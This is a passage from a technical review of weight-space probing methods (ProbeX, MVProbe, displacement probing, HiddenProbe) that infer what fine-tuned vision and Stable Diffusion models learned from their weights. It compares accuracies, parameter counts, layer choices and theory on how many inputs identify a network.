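| DINO | 61.4% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| MAE | 66.6% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 66.3% | 88.5% | 88.1% |

ProbeX beat the dense classifier on every tree, by 9 to 22 percentage points, and the rerun's results were within 3 points of each original score. In the same rerun, a version of ProbeGen adapted to a single layer scored between 61.3% and 78.5%, below ProbeX on all four trees.

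ProbeX's accuracy is a stronger argument for it than its memory savings, since a linear classifier can also be fitted from a table of inner products without storing its coefficients. Linear ProbeX can't express anything the dense classifier can't, so any advantage it has must come from how the two learn from a few hundred examples. On Stable Diffusion models with 200 classes, linear ProbeX scored 95.3% on familiar classes and the dense classifier scored 80.1%. Restricting the coefficients helped far more there than adding the ReLU did, although a better-tuned penalty on the dense classifier might have narrowed the gap.

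### Naming classes that were not in the training set

For the Stable Diffusion models, Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX to output a text embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a phrase, instead of class scores. The embeddings came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For a model trained on otters, ProbeX is trained to output a vector similar to CLIP's vector for "otter". To classify a new model, they compare ProbeX's output with the vectors of all candidate names and choose the closest. This works for any named class, even if none of the models used to train ProbeX had that class.

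| Collection | Classes tested | Dense classifier | ProbeX | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 classes | Seen in training | 80.1% | 97.3% | 0.6% |
| 200 classes | 30 unseen classes | 70.6% | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 classes | Seen in training | 38.2% | 29.6% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 classes | 150 unseen classes | 34.3% | 50.5% | 0.6% |

The 89.8% on unseen classes is impressive, because the training data contained no models of those breeds or objects. But ProbeX chose among only the 30 unseen names. Someone searching a website wouldn't know that a model's class was one of those 30, and adding the 170 familiar names would make the task harder.

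Comparing raw weights is also a stronger baseline than chance. Horwitz and colleagues gave each test model the class of its nearest neighbour among labelled models from the 30 classes. This was right 83.3% of the time with raw weights and 91.3% with ProbeX outputs. The raw comparison was fragile, though, and its accuracy fell to 38.9% when they averaged the distance to the two nearest models of each class, while ProbeX rose to 93.3%.

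In the third row of the table, the dense classifier won. With 1,000 classes and at most five models for each, it identified familiar classes 38.2% of the time and ProbeX only 29.6%. The dense classifier had 210 million parameters here and ProbeX 2.5 million, so the smaller number of shared patterns may have been too restrictive for 850 classes. The rerun in *What Linear Probes Miss* gave ProbeX 35.8%, which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. ProbeX still did much better on the unseen classes, which suggests that the dense classifier's advantage lay in remembering particular classes. (Later methods score far higher on this task, so the weights do contain the answer.)

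Accuracy also depended on the text model. On the 30 unseen classes, it was 86.0% with OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, and 56.4% with BLIP2. CLIP may have an advantage because Stable Diffusion was trained with CLIP's text vectors. In early experiments with the image classifiers, matching weights to text worked for familiar classes but not for new ones. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that it works for new classes in Stable Diffusion because of the model's cross-attention layers, which bring the text prompt into the image generator.

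### Sorting models into trees

ProbeX needs to know which tree a model belongs to, because each tree has its own classifier. Horwitz and colleagues solve this with a separate routing step. They compute the distance between every pair of models on one layer, group nearby models into clusters and average the weights in each cluster to get a centre X̂ₖ. A new model goes to the cluster with the nearest centre:

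R(X) = argminₖ ‖X − X̂ₖ‖

Grouping up to 10,000 models took less than five minutes, and the routing made no mistakes. With this routing, the four image-classifier trees need 9.2 million parameters in total and reach an average accuracy of 79.9%, compared with 282 million parameters and 66.4% for four dense classifiers.

Shin and colleagues confirmed that the trees are easy to separate. They pooled 2,988 models from the three vision-transformer trees, which share one architecture, and a standard clustering algorithm recovered the trees perfectly from every layer they used. This worked because the smallest distance from any model to another tree's average was at least 1.7 times the largest distance from any model to its own tree's average.

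This routing rule always picks a known tree, however far away the nearest one is. Unless someone added a maximum distance, a model from a new tree with the same architecture would get a prediction from the wrong classifier. A new tree needs its own classifier, and training one requires a new set of labelled models. Horwitz and colleagues describe the inability to generalise to new trees as the main limitation of ProbeX. They stress that training ProbeX takes under 10 minutes on a small GPU, but producing the labelled models for one of their trees took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

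### Searching for the layer and the right size

The 10 minutes are for one layer. Nobody knows beforehand which layer will work, so Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX on every layer and chose the one that did best on the validation models. *What Linear Probes Miss* counts 74 layers for each vision transformer and 105 for ResNet-101. At 10 minutes each, the search would take about 12 hours for a transformer and 17.5 hours for ResNet-101.

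Skipping the search for the best layer is risky because ProbeX scores close to chance on some layers. MAE and the supervised transformer have the same architecture but different best layers, so a layer chosen for one tree may not suit another. For vision transformers, *What Linear Probes Miss* found that the value matrices inside the attention layers were the most reliable starting point, although it measured this with its own method.

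A layer that works well on classes seen in training can also do badly on unseen ones. For Stable Diffusion with 200 classes, one layer scored 94.6% on seen classes, less than 3 points below the best layer, but only 66.5% on unseen classes, where the best layer reached 89.8%. A validation set with only seen classes wouldn't reveal such a difference, so it should include some classes that are absent from the training set.

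The inner dimensions need tuning too. Horwitz and colleagues varied them on the supervised vision transformer. Increasing all three together improved accuracy up to 128 and then reduced it. When they increased only the number of probe vectors, accuracy barely changed until 256 and then fell sharply. Changing the length of the shortened responses made little difference, but a longer encoding helped a great deal. Adding more layers to ProbeX led to overfitting.

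The drop with many probe vectors fits the derivation, because adding vectors brings ProbeX closer to the flexibility of the dense classifier, which does worse on this tree. Each extra vector also adds a matrix Mₗ with 16,384 parameters, while the number of training models stays at 700. But the point at which more vectors stop helping probably depends on the training setup. In the rerun in *What Linear Probes Miss*, a version with four times as many probe vectors did better on all four trees, with gains from 0.2 points on MAE to 5.6 on ResNet-101.

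## What learned input vectors miss, and how later methods respond

ProbeX reads a weight matrix X only through its responses to 128 probe vectors. If the matrix has 768 columns, it can change in many ways that leave all 128 responses the same. The smallest example has two columns and one probe vector, u = (1, 0):

| Matrix | Rows | Xu | XᵀXu |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
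| X₂ | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The vector u selects the first column, but the matrices differ only in the second. Multiplying the response by Xᵀ reveals the difference, because XᵀX contains the inner product of every pair of columns.

*What Linear Probes Miss* proves the general case. If there are fewer probe vectors than columns, some non-zero vector w is at right angles to all of them, and adding w to a row of X changes none of the responses. With 128 probe vectors and 768 columns, these undetectable changes span at least 640 dimensions per row. The proof takes X₁ = avᵀ and X₂ = a(v + w)ᵀ, with v·u ≠ 0 for at least one probe vector u. For that u, X₁u and X₂u are equal, but X₁ᵀX₁u and X₂ᵀX₂u differ by ‖a‖²(v·u)w. In the example, a and v are both (1, 0) and w is (0, 1).

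The theorem shows that a second multiplication can separate some pairs of matrices with the same Xu, but it doesn't separate all such pairs. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1, 0) in both columns of the table, just as X₁ does. The second multiplication also isn't always necessary. Applying Xᵀ to the probe vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0) for X₁ and (1, 1) for X₂, so one multiplication is enough to separate them.

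Training also fits the probe vectors to the task, so the blind spot lowers accuracy only if it hides useful information that better vectors would also miss. The theorem doesn't show whether this happens.

### MVProbe's four views

*What Linear Probes Miss*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a method called MVProbe. It computes four responses, or views, from the same matrix, each with its own 128 probe vectors:

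| View | What it describes |
|---|---|
| XU | The incoming weights of each output neuron |
| XᵀV | The outgoing weights of each input neuron |
| XXᵀW | How similar the output neurons are in their incoming weights |
| XᵀXZ | How similar the input neurons are in their outgoing weights |

MVProbe calculates XXᵀW by computing XᵀW first and then multiplying by X. For a 768 × 768 matrix, this takes 151 million multiplications. Computing XXᵀ first and then multiplying by W would give the same result but take 528 million.

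The views can differ greatly in scale. If the entries of an m × n matrix are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², and the probe vectors have length 1, the expected squared size of XXᵀW is

n(n + m + 1)σ² / m

times that of XU. For a 768 × 768 matrix this is 1,537σ², or about 15 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.15 for 0.01. MVProbe therefore standardises each response, separately for every model and view. It subtracts the mean of all the response's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Linear layers with a ReLU then combine the four views into a prediction.

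The table gives accuracies for predicting which classes each image classifier was trained on, where chance is 50%. ProbeX (×4) is ProbeX with 512 probe vectors instead of 128.

| Method | ResNet-101 | Supervised transformer | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX | 81.61 | 88.08 | 77.11 | 72.54 |
| ProbeX (×4) | 87.16 | 90.33 | 77.26 | 73.25 |
| MVProbe, XU only | 90.42 | 89.09 | 78.35 | 74.17 |
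| MVProbe, XU and XᵀV | 91.24 | 89.88 | 79.74 | 76.01 |
| MVProbe, all four views | 92.24 | 92.33 | 81.62 | 78.29 |

MVProbe also did better than ProbeX on 311 of the 327 layers in these networks, so the advantage doesn't depend on one lucky layer.

The gap is much larger for Stable Diffusion models with 1,000 classes. MVProbe identified 97.88% of classes seen in training, while ProbeX identified 35.75%. On unseen classes, MVProbe scored 97.96% and ProbeX scored 52.42%. With 200 classes, both methods scored above 98% on seen classes.

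### Does the blind spot explain the gain?

On ResNet-101, the blind spot explains little of MVProbe's lead over ProbeX. The XU view alone accounts for 8.8 of the 10.6 points, even though it has the same number of probe vectors as ProbeX and the same kind of blind spot. On the other three trees, the XU view accounts for only about a quarter of the lead, so the additional views matter more there.

Standardisation is one reason for the better XU result. Averaged over all layers, it raised the accuracy of the full MVProbe by 4.1 points on ResNet-101, 4.2 on DINO, 1.6 on the supervised transformer and 0.8 on MAE. But the layer and training settings may matter just as much. Shin and colleagues reached 89.18% on ResNet-101 with a single XU view and no standardisation, on a different layer. *What Linear Probes Miss* lists 83.23% for ProbeX on another ResNet layer, so the ProbeX figure in the main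 comparison isn't its best result.

Balancing the views doesn't fully explain why standardisation works. Dividing each response by its Euclidean length also gives all views the same size, but average accuracy was 73.40% with that method and 85.87% with standardisation. Standardisation differs only in that it subtracts the mean and makes the result larger by a constant factor. For a response of 98,304 numbers, the factor is √98,304, or about 314. Standardisation may help partly because it gives the numbers a convenient size for training.

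The views that multiply twice are important on Stable Diffusion. On one layer of the 1,000-class models, ProbeX scored 9.4%, while MVProbe scored 9.8% with only XU and XᵀV and 89.4% with all four views. Extra probe vectors don't achieve this. When Shin and colleagues gave ProbeX 512 vectors on the layer used for the main comparison, it scored only 32.22% on seen classes.

The reason may be LoRA's random initialization, which causes almost the opposite problem to the blind spot. These models store their change as a product BA, and training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If each run draws its own A, two models of the same class can have similar columns in B but very different rows in A.

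Suppose two such models have the changes gaᵀ and gbᵀ, with g = (1, 2), a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The models belong to the same class, but their plain responses to u = (1, −1) are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). For w = (1, 0), XXᵀw is (1, 2) for both models. The second multiplication helps here by removing an irrelevant difference between the plain responses.

This explanation is untested, but it fits one measurement in *What Linear Probes Miss*. On the same layer, the paper tested how well the similarity of two models' responses predicted whether the models had the same class. The AUROC was 0.855 for XU, 0.995 for XXᵀ and 0.507, close to chance, for XᵀX. This order is expected if A is mostly random, because XᵀX depends heavily on the rows of A.

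### How large MVProbe is

The MVProbe classifier described in the appendix of *What Linear Probes Miss* is much larger than ProbeX. For a 768 × 768 matrix, each view's response has 768 × 128 = 98,304 numbers, which a linear layer reduces to 128. That layer would need 12.6 million parameters, and four such layers would need 50.3 million. A dense weight classifier for the same matrix and 100 classes has 59 million, so MVProbe would save very few parameters.

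Shin and colleagues describe their architecture as the same but count 34.4 million parameters. They use one 768 × 128 matrix to shorten the response to every probe vector in a view, as in ProbeX. Most of the parameters are in the encoder, which reduces the resulting 65,536 numbers to 512.

| Part | Appendix description | Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe vectors | 0.39 million | 0.39 million |
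| Projections | 50.33 million | 0.39 million |
| Encoder | 0.26 million | 33.55 million |
| Class scores | 0.05 million | 0.05 million |
| Total | 51.0 million | 34.4 million |

The smaller count is probably right for the code that produced the published results. *What Linear Probes Miss* reports that MVProbe uses 537 million operations per model. If one multiplication counts as one operation, this matches the layout used by Shin and colleagues, while the layout in the appendix needs about 504 million.

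By the same method, ProbeX (×4) has about 34.1 million parameters, so MVProbe's lead over it can't come from having more parameters. Ordinary ProbeX has about 8.6 million in these comparisons, more than the 2.3 million counted in the previous section, because its encoding here has 512 numbers instead of 128.

At a width of 768, MVProbe has about 40% fewer parameters than the dense classifier, but the saving grows with the width because the encoder stays the same size. For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, the smaller layout would have about 50 million parameters, the appendix's layout about 1.1 billion, and the dense classifier 26.8 billion.

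Training MVProbe on the vision transformers took 2.05 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 1.86 for ProbeX. MVProbe's peak GPU memory was also higher, at 2,172 MiB compared with 540, but this is still small.

### Subtracting what the models share

Models in the same tree share a starting matrix S, and fine-tuning changes it by Δ. A model's response to a probe vector u is therefore Su + Δu, and only Δu differs between models in the tree. Shin and colleagues subtract S before probing, a method they call displacement probing.

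They keep MVProbe's four views, but for the views that multiply twice, they subtract SᵀS from XᵀX instead of computing ΔᵀΔ. With single numbers, if S is 2 and X is 3, XᵀX − SᵀS is 9 − 4 = 5, whereas Δ² is (3 − 2)² = 1. They do this because a small gradient step changes XᵀX by an amount that depends on the layer's inputs and on how changing those inputs would affect the loss. The accumulated change should therefore show which features the model learned.

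A refined version learns the matrix to subtract. This reference starts as the average of the training models' weights and changes slightly during training. The table compares several references, all with the same four views:

| Matrix subtracted | ResNet-101 | Supervised transformer | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MVProbe) | 91.09 | 92.41 | 81.24 | 77.88 |
| Random, same size as S | 91.19 | 92.28 | 82.46 | 76.82 |
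| Starting weights S | 96.82 | 95.93 | 83.84 | 77.89 |
| Average of training models | 95.36 | 95.47 | 84.80 | 77.84 |
| Learned reference | 97.33 | 96.51 | 85.24 | 79.11 |

Subtracting S removed more than half of the remaining errors on ResNet-101 but made no difference on DINO, where only the learned reference beat MVProbe, by just 1.2 points. Shin and colleagues chose layers separately for MVProbe and displacement probing, so some rows compare different layers. When they used MVProbe's layers for both in another experiment, the learned reference still raised average accuracy from 85.78% to 89.05%.

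It may seem odd that subtracting a constant helps at all. It adds the same offset to every model's response, and a classifier could learn such an offset by itself. Shin and colleagues tested this by adding a trainable offset to each view:

| Offset added to the responses | ResNet-101 | Supervised transformer | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from zero | 91.11 | 92.59 | 78.49 | 77.70 |
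| Trained from the value that subtracts the average model | 96.70 | 94.92 | 83.28 | 78.50 |

Both offsets have the same capacity, so the large difference on ResNet-101 must come from where training starts. A classifier that could in principle cancel the shared weights doesn't learn to do so from a few hundred models.

Standardisation probably makes this worse. In the probed layers, the average fine-tuned matrix differs from S by only 1.6% to 4.0% of the length of S. Suppose a response is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and a useful part, from fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Standardising the response leaves the useful part's standard deviation at about 0.03. Subtracting the shared part first lets standardisation raise it to 1.

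The learned reference doesn't require the original weights, which may be unavailable for models with no listed parent. Starting it from S instead of the average changed accuracy by at most 0.32 points. However, the method does require the training models to be sorted into the correct trees. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5% of the training models with models from other trees, accuracy on the three vision transformers fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points.

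For Stable Diffusion, the LoRA product is already the change from the starting weights, so only the learned reference can add anything. With 1,000 classes, it raised accuracy from 98.00% to 99.04% on seen classes and from 97.09% to 98.48% on unseen ones. "Unseen" slightly overstates the separation, because Shin and colleagues used validation models to choose which stage of training to keep, and 133 of the 150 unseen classes appear in both the validation and test sets. They note that MVProbe's evaluation follows the same protocol.

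### More expressive views don't keep helping

If MVProbe works because it separates more matrices, multiplying a third or fourth time should help further. Shin and colleagues prove that further multiplications do separate more matrices. With 768 × 768 matrices and 128 probe vectors, each multiplication from the 2nd to the 1,281st separates some pair that the earlier ones could not.

They then added views with three and four multiplications to MVProbe and compared them with controls that had equally many views but no more than two multiplications:

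| Views | ResNet-101 | Supervised transformer | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three multiplications | 93.66 | 92.78 | 81.12 | 77.18 |
| Control of the same size | 92.36 | 92.75 | 81.49 | 78.63 |
| Up to four multiplications | 93.46 | 92.83 | 81.36 | 77.04 |
| Control of the same size | 92.22 | 93.24 | 82.02 | 78.72 |

The additional multiplications helped on ResNet-101, but on the other trees they made almost no difference or did worse than the controls. *What Linear Probes Miss* also found gains on ResNet-101 and a loss on DINO.

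This is good evidence that more expressive views don't generally give better predictions. It is weaker evidence about why going from one multiplication to two helps, since the controls also include views that multiply twice. The subtraction results are more direct evidence, because subtracting a fixed matrix from X gave some of the largest gains without making XU able to separate any new pair of matrices.

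### Smaller classifiers and a shared encoder

Displacement probing also works with fewer probe vectors. To match MVProbe with 128 vectors per view, the version with a learned reference needed 6 on ResNet-101, 24 on the supervised transformer, 32 on MAE and 96 on DINO. The encoder shrinks in proportion, so the ResNet classifier falls from 34.5 to 2.2 million parameters, including the reference.

With 128 vectors per view, separate classifiers for the four trees have 139.47 million parameters in total. Most of these are in the encoders, so Shin and colleagues also trained one encoder for all the trees, keeping separate probe vectors, projections and references. This reduced the total to 38.65 million. Average accuracy fell from 89.05% to 87.61%, about half the drop from sharing an encoder that takes raw weights as input. With the shared encoder, each additional tree would add about 1.3 million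 parameters instead of 34.9 million.

The learned reference has an entry for every weight, so it grows as fast as the matrix, from 0.59 million entries at width 768 to 268 million at width 16,384. At the larger width, it would be about five times as large as the rest of the classifier. Subtracting the starting weights or the average instead avoids training those parameters but still requires storing the matrix.

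### Baseline scores differ between papers

The two papers test the same methods on the same collection of models and get different results:

| Method | Source | ResNet-101 | Supervised transformer | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | *What Linear Probes Miss* | 55.20 | 55.80 | 54.83 | 55.69 |
| StatNN | Shin and colleagues | 65.83 | 52.43 | 50.54 | 50.53 |
| ProbeX (×4) | *What Linear Probes Miss* | 87.16 | 90.33 | 77.26 | 73.25 |
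| ProbeX (×4) | Shin and colleagues | 89.89 | 89.17 | 77.02 | 69.87 |
| MVProbe | *What Linear Probes Miss* | 92.24 | 92.33 | 81.62 | 78.29 |
| MVProbe | Shin and colleagues | 91.09 | 92.41 | 81.24 | 77.88 |

MVProbe's scores in the two papers agree to within about a point, but its lead over ProbeX (×4) on ResNet-101 is 5.1 points in one paper and 1.2 in the other. On DINO the lead is 5.0 and 8.0 points. The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference. *What Linear Probes Miss* used layer 67 for ResNet-101 and layer 47 for DINO, while Shin and colleagues tested ProbeX (×4) on layers 98 and 59. It's safer to compare methods within one paper than to take a baseline from one and a new result from the other.

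Layer numbers may not match the order in which the network runs. The collection sorts layers alphabetically by name, so block 10 of a transformer comes right after block 1. Shin and colleagues give the example of a matrix numbered 53 that is at position 40 in running order.

### How many inputs identify a network

Another way to avoid blind spots is to run the whole network on enough inputs to determine what function it computes. *Finite Probes Suffice* proves that this is possible for networks built from analytic functions, which are functions that a power series describes around every point. If a family of such networks has q parameters, almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough. Two networks in the family that give the same outputs on all of these inputs compute the same function everywhere.

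For a network with 4,970 parameters, that means 9,941 inputs. Methods such as ProbeGen use 128, so in practice they rely on distinguishing between the networks they are likely to be used on, without identifying each one exactly.

Reading the hidden layers as well greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. For an ordinary fully connected network, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough. This result requires an activation function that is analytic, one-to-one and not a polynomial, and it excludes a negligible set of parameter values.

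The proof recovers the network one layer at a time. Undoing the activation function leaves linear equations for the layer's weights and biases. Suppose a neuron receives the input vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its values before the activation function are 1, 3 and 0. The first value gives a bias of 1, and the other two then give weights of 2 and −1. A neuron with d inputs has d weights and a bias, so finding them all takes d + 1 suitable input vectors.

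ReLU networks have no such guarantee. A ReLU network could output zero everywhere except for a narrow spike between 0.1 and 0.3. On the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1, its outputs would all be zero, the same as those of a network with no spike. Any finite set of inputs leaves room for such a spike. *Finite Probes Suffice* therefore proves a weaker result for ReLU networks, that enough random inputs identify the function approximately with high probability.

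For attention layers, the paper shows that d(2h + 1) + 1 specially structured inputs are sufficient, where d is the width and h is the number of attention heads. At width 768 with 12 heads, that is 19,201 short sequences. The theorem does not cover the feed-forward layers and normalisation steps of a real transformer.

These theorems show that the responses contain the information, and the paper also proves that a suitable classifier can use them to approximate any continuous property of the function. None of these results shows that training on a limited number of example networks will find that classifier. The trainable offsets above illustrate how large the gap can be between what is possible and what training finds.

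HiddenProbe, the method that accompanies the theory, runs learned inputs through each network and keeps the responses of every layer. It combines the neurons in a hidden layer with a function that ignores their order, so it doesn't need models from the same tree. It beat ProbeGen on all 11 benchmarks with the same number of parameters, though some margins were small:

| Task | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
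|---|---|---|
| Naming stored digits | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Naming stored clothing | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Ranking classifiers of street-number photographs (τ) | 0.873 | 0.957 |
| Ranking small transformers trained on news texts (τ) | 0.885 | 0.916 |

HiddenProbe often matched ProbeGen with half as many inputs. But both methods have to run the whole network during training, which MVProbe and displacement probing avoid.

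### Language models

None of these three papers tests its method on language models with billions of parameters. *Finite Probes Suffice* uses small transformers trained on digits and news texts, and leaves language models to future work. The largest matrices used to score MVProbe and displacement probing come from vision models and Stable Diffusion. Shin and colleagues consider language models the most promising next step, because these models form large trees and have much larger matrices. *What Linear Probes Miss* also cites 2024 work in which Putterman and colleagues use a different kind of network to learn from the thin LoRA matrices of large fine-tuned models.

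Reading the weights would be a bigger problem than storing the classifier. At width 16,384, one layer from each of 700 fully fine-tuned models takes 376 GB. The probe vectors change at every training step, so the outputs they produce can't be computed once and saved, as activations can for a linear probe. Training for 500 passes, as in these papers, would mean reading 188 TB from disk or keeping the 376 GB in GPU memory.

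LoRA models would take far fewer resources to test, because a researcher can compute all four of MVProbe's views from their thin matrices. For 700 models of this width at rank 16, those matrices take up only 0.7 GB.
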